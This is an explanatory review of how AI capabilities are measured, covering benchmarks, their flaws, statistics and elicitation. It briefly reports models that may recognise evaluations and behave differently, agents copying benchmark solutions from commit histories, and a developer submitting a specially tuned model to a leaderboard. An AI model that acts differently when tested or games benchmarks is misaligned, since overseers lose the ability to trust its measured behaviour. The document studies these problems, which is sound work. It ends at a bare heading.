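# Assessing what AI systems can do now and soon, and the resources it takes

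## What is being assessed, and the basic terms

Capability assessment is the study of what AI systems can do today, what they will be able to do in the next few years, and how much computing, data, money and time those abilities require. Governments use it to identify models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical weapons, and investors use it to decide how many data centres to pay for.

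Before 2020 the field consisted mainly of charts of how much computing went into notable models and surveys of researchers on when machines would match people. Scaling laws appeared in 2020. These are fitted formulas for predicting a model's performance from its size, data and computing. From 2023 testers increasingly gave models tools and long assignments instead of exam questions, because companies had begun to build agents, which are systems that work on their own for minutes or hours.

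### Three questions in one evaluation

These questions are hard to answer separately, as one evaluation shows. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing unit in the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On PortBench, a private test in which the model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, CAISI (2026) measured 44% for DeepSeek and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those scores describe what the models can do now, but they also depend on a decision about resources, because CAISI capped the budget at 1 million tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) by its own weighted count.

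CAISI also put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier. To convert scores into months, it had to pool 16 benchmarks across 35 models and fit trend lines by release date, which is already part of making a forecast. If the lag holds, a Chinese model would match GPT-5.5 about eight months after GPT-5.5's release. Whether it holds depends partly on chips and money.

The cost figures, in turn, have to be read with the scores, because a low price means little unless one knows what the model can do. CAISI compared DeepSeek's costs only with those of GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

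### How developers make and run a model

Most of the systems being assessed are large language models. In the stage called pretraining, a developer starts with text cut into tokens and a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

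Loss measures how well it went. It is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the errors are 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss L is their average, about 1.39. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power L, which is 4 here. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens.

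Scaling laws are usually about loss because it is easy to measure and tends to fall smoothly as models grow. But buyers don't choose models by their loss. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the relationship between loss or benchmark scores and general intelligence unclear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and RAND staff checked.

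After pretraining, a network continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on examples and on human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming jobs. The model attempts each task many times, and a program checks whether the number matches the correct answer or the code passes its tests. Training then raises the probability of whatever steps led to success. Models trained this way tend to write out long stretches of working before they answer.

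A trained model's parameters normally stay fixed when people use it. The model only produces tokens, so for anything beyond conversation it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes a fairly ordinary harness from the UK AI Security Institute. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, the harness runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output to the transcript, and the model continues from there. Once the transcript passes 130,000 tokens, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns, so that the transcript stays within the amount of text the model can take in at once.

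Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. People often confuse this with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a network with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

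Inference compute is the arithmetic done to run the finished model, roughly two operations per parameter per token. For the same network, one attempt at a task that uses 10 million tokens takes around 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about one three-millionth of the training compute, but every attempt requires it again. Testers usually state inference compute in tokens or dollars.

### What a score depends on

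It is common to speak of a model's score on a benchmark as though the number belonged to the model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, gives a formula for what it really belongs to. With words in place of most of the symbols, it comes to this:

$$\text{score} = h(\text{ability},\ \text{harness},\ \text{budget},\ \text{grader}) + \text{noise}$$

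Here h is how the test turns ability into a score, and it differs between benchmarks and between versions of the same benchmark. The ability is that of one model on one date, and the harness includes the prompts. The equation works as a checklist, and most of its items have changed scores in real cases. Costa does not fit the equation to data.

A model's name can refer to more than one checkpoint (a saved state of the network). Anthropic gave the UK institute two successive checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and according to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer one was the first model to solve both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Any report of a Mythos Preview result therefore needs to specify which checkpoint was tested.

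A new version of a test can make the same difference between systems look larger. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. METR revised the measure in January 2026. Costa's fit to seven systems with results under both versions implies that if one system's time horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is about 2.3 times as long on the new one. With so few systems, any factor from 2.0 to 2.6 would fit.

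The effects of harness and budget are harder to separate. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to differences in prompt, harness and token budget without saying how much each contributes. McFadyen and colleagues isolate the effect of budget better by holding the harness fixed. The usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many disciplines, is 64,000 tokens per question. They allowed 5 million, and scores kept improving well past the usual limit, though extra tokens helped much less on some other benchmarks. However, in one of their two conditions, the harness reported whether each answer was right and allowed up to 999 submissions, help that a user with an unsolved problem would not have.

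The grader is also part of the set-up. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but free-form answers need a judge, which is now often another language model. McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to mark Humanity's Last Exam and a medical benchmark. Costa cites work in which the same answers got different scores when the researchers changed the judge. So a gap between two models' scores is evidence about the models only if the rest of the set-up was the same, and published comparisons often mix set-ups.

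### Ability, habit and effect

Capability means what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, as distinct from what it usually does. A model may be able to write working attack code but refuse nearly every request for it, so a test of the public version would measure its refusals rather than its ability. This is why developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards for national-security tests, as CAISI said when it announced new testing agreements in May 2026. Some of the strongest models also appear to recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, a problem The Indian Express describes in a profile of METR. A test of such a model may fail to show either what it can do or what it usually does.

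Real-world effects are further removed still, because whether a capable model changes the economy also depends on people, firms and laws. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and societal transformation, and show how much the choice of target matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap presumably reflects a belief in slow adoption, but some of it comes from wording, because answers to such surveys vary with how the questions are framed. METR also found a gap between capability and real-world effect. While the time horizons it measured for AI models were rising fast, experienced programmers in its 2025 trial were 19% slower with AI tools. METR later estimated a speedup of about 20%.

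### Who does the assessing

Developers know the most about their systems because they have the unreleased versions, the training compute and the logs, but they also have a product to sell. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it near GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the difference seems to come from which benchmarks each side chose, so neither side need have faked anything. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's figure on GPQA-Diamond, a science test.

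Other cases look worse. In 2025 Meta gave LM Arena, a public leaderboard, a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed substantially from the one it released. Sarma and colleagues also cite Stanford work that found outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report.

METR started in 2023 and has about 30 staff. According to The Indian Express, its money comes mainly from philanthropies. It accepts free computing credits from the big AI companies, but no cash, in exchange for helping to test their models. Its early access therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, which could make it too lenient, while its roots in the AI safety community could make it too harsh. Its staff say they do not favour any outcome. METR's accuracy matters a lot because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit of public evidence came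 from its time-horizon programme.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks training compute and builds benchmarks. It works largely from outside the companies, so for many closed models it has to estimate what the developer will not publish. It has also had a conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's result. Outsiders could no longer tell from the score alone whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, though its access does not show that it did.

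The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests many models before release, but only if their developers agree. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. It also cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

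The administration dropped the request in October, if the Telegraph story behind The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) is right. The institute is not a disinterested party either, because it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers and Britain wants it to lead the world in AI testing.

In May all five major US developers were giving CAISI early access, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations. However, it has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked it to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for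 AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The centre says on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page that its job includes ensuring US dominance of international standards. This is relevant when it evaluates a Chinese model. In the DeepSeek evaluation, it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests after seeing the results, but outsiders cannot inspect a private test like PortBench.

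University groups mostly access models as customers do, or download the open ones. They test closed models after release, with safeguards on and usually without knowing what was in the training data. They have less to gain from a high score than a developer does, though a benchmark probably gets more attention if the best models do badly on it.

Forecasting bodies such as Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts, generally have no special access to models. They rely on published scores, so any flaws in those scores carry over into their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that where forecasters bet money, people with stakes in AI companies may have reason to manipulate the price, which is easiest on long-range questions that few people trade.

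## How capability tests are built and where they fail

The tasks in a benchmark stand in for an ability that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, an older maths benchmark. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

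### From an ability to a score

The builder of a capability test first names the ability to be measured and says what that ability excludes. The GSM8K paper does this fairly well. It limits the test to basic arithmetic and notes that the questions are hard partly because of the reading they require, so a model can fail one without being bad at maths.

The next step is to choose the tasks, which are a sample from a much larger set of equally suitable ones. Drawing them at random from a defined list is the soundest method, but builders often reuse existing material. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that bans calculators. Its numbers are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

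A capability test also needs a grader. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished maths problems whose top level, Tier 4, is research mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program marks it right or wrong. Automatic grading can still go wrong. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a grader fault on one problem in January 2026. Regrading showed that five model configurations had solved it.

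A human baseline makes a test score easier to interpret, but it is expensive. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers $50 an hour or more. Cheaper baselines are hard to interpret. Epoch AI ran a competition for human teams on a small part of FrontierMath. In *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, it estimates the human score at between 30% and 50%, but cautions that the teams had too few subject experts.

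Finally, the builder keeps some tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. The builder also publishes the test with a version number, because later corrections change what a score means.

### Whether the test measures the ability it names

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is named for. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality. They check it by asking whether the tasks cover the whole ability or trait, whether the scores agree with scores on other tests of it and differ from scores on tests of other things, and whether they predict performance outside the test.

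Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers did not always agree (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review.

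In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities and the tests measure them, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. But pairs of benchmarks meant to test the same ability mostly did not agree more closely than other pairs, except those for summarisation. In one analysis, using the same answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same ability.

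Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions that a man and a woman both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly.

This result supports the modest claim that a label like "reasoning" often adds little to what one could guess from a model's overall strength. It doesn't prove that the capability tests are bad. Strong models tend to be better at nearly everything, so valid tests of two different abilities could still produce the same ranking. Desai and colleagues say they did not remove this general factor. They also tested only single questions and answers, not agents.

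### Broken items

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software repair tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. The projects' own programmers wrote each task's tests to check one particular fix.

OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct repair under any other name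 fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. For example, one task describes a single bug but tests the fixes for three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. The auditors picked ones that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find faults. The 82 bad problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 and all the rest were sound, a perfect model would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. The audit did not cover the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, so it could easily have missed tests that accept wrong repairs.

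OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports a separate audit of the whole set that judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figure also includes tasks with tests that accept incomplete fixes, which may explain part of the difference.

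If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from lax tests and some from lucky guesses. Others may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

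Even carefully written tests can contain many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, yet in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of its 350 problems and removed 12 more, which is 42% of the set. Scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. In this case, the errors distorted the models' scores more than their rankings.

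### Contamination

OpenAI's staff became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems they had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one problem, which involves the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

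To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem on the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the reference repair and had 15 turns to vary its approach. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the solution in the worst cases. All three models could reproduce some repairs or problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of one problem and its repair from the ID alone.

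This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but much weaker evidence of how far that raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples without counting the contaminated problems or estimating the points gained. A model that remembers a repair might have managed it anyway, and knowing what changed in Django 4.1 is useful to a Django programmer. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work therefore goes further than its evidence, although the test is clearly a poor guide for the highest-scoring models.

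### Saturation

Reported scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. The first figure was the best score at the benchmark's launch in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, reported the 97.6% for its own model in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), using the corrected version of the test.

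Other tests have also saturated. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) tracked 52 reasoning benchmarks and found that at least one model family had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the remaining 25, 60% dated from 2025. Scores often level off below 100%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Lee points out that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores shouldn't be able to rise much further. Some tests last longer. GPQA, a science test, took about two years to saturate, which Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* cites as evidence against pessimism about benchmarks.

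A saturated test shows that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far beyond it the model is. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated the tests Anthropic used to rule out a dangerous level of research ability in its models. The company then relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recounts. Even when models saturate a test, harder problems can remain in the same subject. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on 68 unsolved problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*.

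### Why easily marked tasks dominate

Test builders tend to choose tasks with short, checkable answers because a program can grade them. Testing another model then costs little more than running it, and every model is graded the same way. An essay or a business plan needs a qualified reader each time, and two readers may disagree. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that experts can finish within hours and whose output is easy to grade.

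Lee notes that real jobs, unlike benchmark tasks, depend on other people and have goals that change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Reinforcement learning, like benchmarks, also needs tasks that can be marked automatically, so models probably improve fastest on the kind of work in benchmarks. Average scores would then overstate progress on everything else.

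Public benchmarks can leave large gaps even within subjects that regulators care about. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 public benchmark questions to the capabilities in the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, and none concerned self-replication or evading human oversight.

### How much of a gap is noise

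Suppose model A answers 120 of 200 questions correctly (60%) and model B answers 132 (66%). With a different 200 questions of the same kind, both scores would have come out somewhat differently. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a score p on n independent questions it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 3.5 percentage points for A and 3.3 for B. If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of 3.5² + 3.3², or 4.8 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true gap could be anything from −3 to +15 points, and B may not be better than A.

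But A and B answered the same questions, and many of those were easy for both or hard for both. Such questions say nothing about which model is better. A paired comparison uses the questions on which they disagree. Let b be the number that only B got right and c the number that only A got right:

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If b is 20 and c is 8, the standard error is 2.6 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so B is probably better. If b is 50 and c is 38, the totals are still 66% and 60%, but the standard error is 4.7 points and the lead could easily be luck. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell which case applies. That is a good reason to publish results question by question, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) urges on broader grounds.

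Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, and often they are not. Five questions about one passage tend to go right or wrong together, and the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects. With m questions in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between results in the same cluster, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the 200 questions come from 40 passages with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3, the factor is about 1.5, which raises the paired standard error from 2.6 points to 3.9. The interval becomes roughly −2 to 14, so B's lead is in doubt again because the interval includes zero.

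Chance also affects which problems a model solves when it takes the same test twice. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 through two interfaces. The model solved six problems each time, and eight different problems across the two runs.

The simple formula for standard error is unreliable when scores are near 100%. A model that answers 200 out of 200 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, which would imply that it never fails. A better rule of thumb for a perfect score on n questions is that the true error rate could be as high as 3/n, or 1.5% in this case. Scores near 100% also differ by only a handful of questions, so a few broken questions can determine how the models rank.

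Two of FrontierMath Tier 4's 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to just under 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 has 87.8% in OpenAI's table, or 36 correct. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable did and four more, the difference could be due to chance. When two equally good models differ on four problems, one of them solves all four one time in eight. These calculations are easy, but only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

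### Repairs and their price

Held-out questions are the standard defence against contamination. OpenAI had access to 28 of FrontierMath's original Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 private. If OpenAI had trained on its 28, its models should have done better on those problems. Epoch AI found instead that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, though with so few problems the difference was not statistically significant. Held-out sets tend to be small, and keeping them secret means that fewer people can spot errors. Outsiders could check SWE-bench Pro themselves, but FrontierMath's users had to wait for Epoch AI to find the mistakes.

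Another defence against contamination is to test models on new questions. On ExploitBench, where models turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model's training data included some of these flaws, so it built a version using flaws that were at most three months old. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination or harder questions may explain these drops, and the total scores aren't enough to separate the two effects.

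Experts can grade work that no program can mark. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and Epoch AI suggests that law reviews and writing contests could do the same. The grading went smoothly because the judges and their rules were already in place. Where they are not, the tester has to recruit and train graders and pay them again for every new model, so such tests tend to be small and infrequent.

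Rubrics lower the cost of grading. An expert lists what a good answer should contain, and a less expensive grader, often a language model, checks each point. The list can miss things that matter, and the grader's own habits can affect the scores. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge was a better predictor of how similar their rankings were than whether they tested the same concept. Some testers therefore add direct comparisons between answers. On its test of multi-week office projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on the rubric and on the quality of its analysis, but did worse on presentation.

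The main drawback of nearly all these repairs is that they make scores harder to compare over time. The rise from 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4 spans two versions of the test, since Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. The change hardly affects the starting score. A score of 5% means two or three problems solved, and even if those were all among the 31 sound problems, the leading model in July 2025 scored below 10% on that set.

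The faulty problems matter much more for the scores in between. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 problems out of 48, and if it could not have scored on any of the faulty ones, it solved about 60% of the sound ones. The last increase, to 97.6%, would then be much smaller than it looks. Rerunning old models on the new version settles such questions, and Epoch AI has done this for some of them. But each rerun costs money and is only possible while the developer still offers the old model. Otherwise, analysts have to link the two versions statistically, using models tested on both.

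## Getting a system to show what it can do

A model may fail a sound test because it lacks the ability or because its testers set it up badly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes an imaginary clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and dated model, without letting it reason in writing, use tools or search the web. The model does badly. This shows only that one weak model failed in one bare set-up, but a newspaper reports that AI fails at diagnosis.

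A high score can mislead too, if it depends on help that users won't have. The harness may have shown the model which of its answers were right, or the developer may have tuned a special version for the test, as Meta did for LM Arena. Elicitation, which means getting a system to show its full ability, therefore has to be thorough without revealing the answers.

### From prompts to fine-tuning

The easiest thing to change is the prompt, meaning the instructions, examples and answer format. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra scored 77% on a set of competition maths problems with its chain of thought (CoT), or written working, turned off. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt raised the score by 12 points, although the numbers had nothing to do with the problems. On a test of strategic scheming, adding ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

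Tools let a model run code or search documents, but clean measurements of how much they add are hard to find. Gringras and Salahshoor use a rough figure of 69% for how much performance a model keeps without tools, but acknowledge that the comparison behind it also changes the model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a cleaner test on unsolved conjectures about integer sequences, in which an offline library of maths papers made no difference. In the same test, a more elaborate harness with memory and helper agents did no better than a basic one.

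Changing the harness can also make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

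More reasoning and repeated attempts take more computing because the model has to produce more tokens. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, is usually the most demanding option. It requires training examples, computing and, for a closed model, the developer's cooperation. It can bring out an ability that no prompt brings out, but it can also teach the model something new, in which case the score no longer describes the original model. McFadyen and colleagues and the testers in the two cases below didn't change the parameters, so their results can't show how much fine-tuning would add.

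### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The benchmark's games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares how many actions a model takes with how many people needed, so wasteful solutions score lower.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

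| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses are run at "high" effort, the gap is even wider, with Astra scoring 54.8% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the other. Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points under the Standard harness but almost nothing under the other, where Astra was already close to 100%. ARC Prize doesn't explain why Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning under the Standard harness.

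ARC Prize wants a minimal interface so that it can compare developers fairly, and it thinks a future general AI should be able to cope with one. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products. The company benefits from that argument, but it is a good one in this case. The adapter mostly keeps the model from losing its earlier reasoning, without giving hints about the games or adding outside tools, so 62.7% looks like an underestimate of what a customer could get from Astra. The Standard harness may also disadvantage some models more than others, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning presumably loses more when that reasoning disappears.

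Some news coverage compared scores from different harnesses. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

### Performance as a function of budget

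A model can also fail because it runs out of tokens. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In the institute's suite of short hacking exercises, around 8% of the tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens.

In its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points:

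$$\text{success rate} \approx a + b\,\log_2(\text{tokens})$$

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results. If each doubling adds 4 points, going from 1 million to 8 million tokens adds 12 points, but gaining another 12 requires increasing the total to 64 million.

This pattern must eventually end, because no score can exceed 100%. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no levelling off. By contrast, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a plateau for models from every release period it covers. Whether scores level off probably depends a lot on the kind of task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tried levelled off within the usual budget. An agent that writes code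 can run it and fix what breaks, but a model giving medical advice gets no such feedback.

Agents need larger token budgets for longer tasks. AISI compared the tokens agents need for a task with the time a skilled person takes, and found that tokens grow with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person eight times as long would therefore need roughly four to eight times as many tokens. When the budget is too small, agents fail the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

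The token budget even affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates that the best models can do two-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and 14-hour tasks with 50 million, though the 14-hour figure is rough. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier kept the 2.5 million cap, even though it knew the cap understated what the models could do, because without it they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

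### Repeated attempts

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice, testers don't know p. If they ran n attempts and c of them succeeded, the usual estimate is

$$\hat P_k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

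The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. Suppose two of four attempts succeeded. Only one of the six possible pairs contains no success, so the estimate for k = 2 is 5/6, or 83%.

Getting at least one success in ten attempts is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run the tests, and an attacker will notice when an attack works. Someone with ten business plans from the same model may not know which is best, and if the model writes a good plan 10% of the time, choosing one at random still gives them a 10% chance of a good one. McFadyen and colleagues found that several separate attempts helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, two question-and-answer tests. On both tests, a user would often struggle to pick out the right answer.

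The formula also goes wrong when attempts at the same problem fail together. If a model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 10%, but a thousand more attempts at each problem won't raise the share it solves.

### 68 open problems

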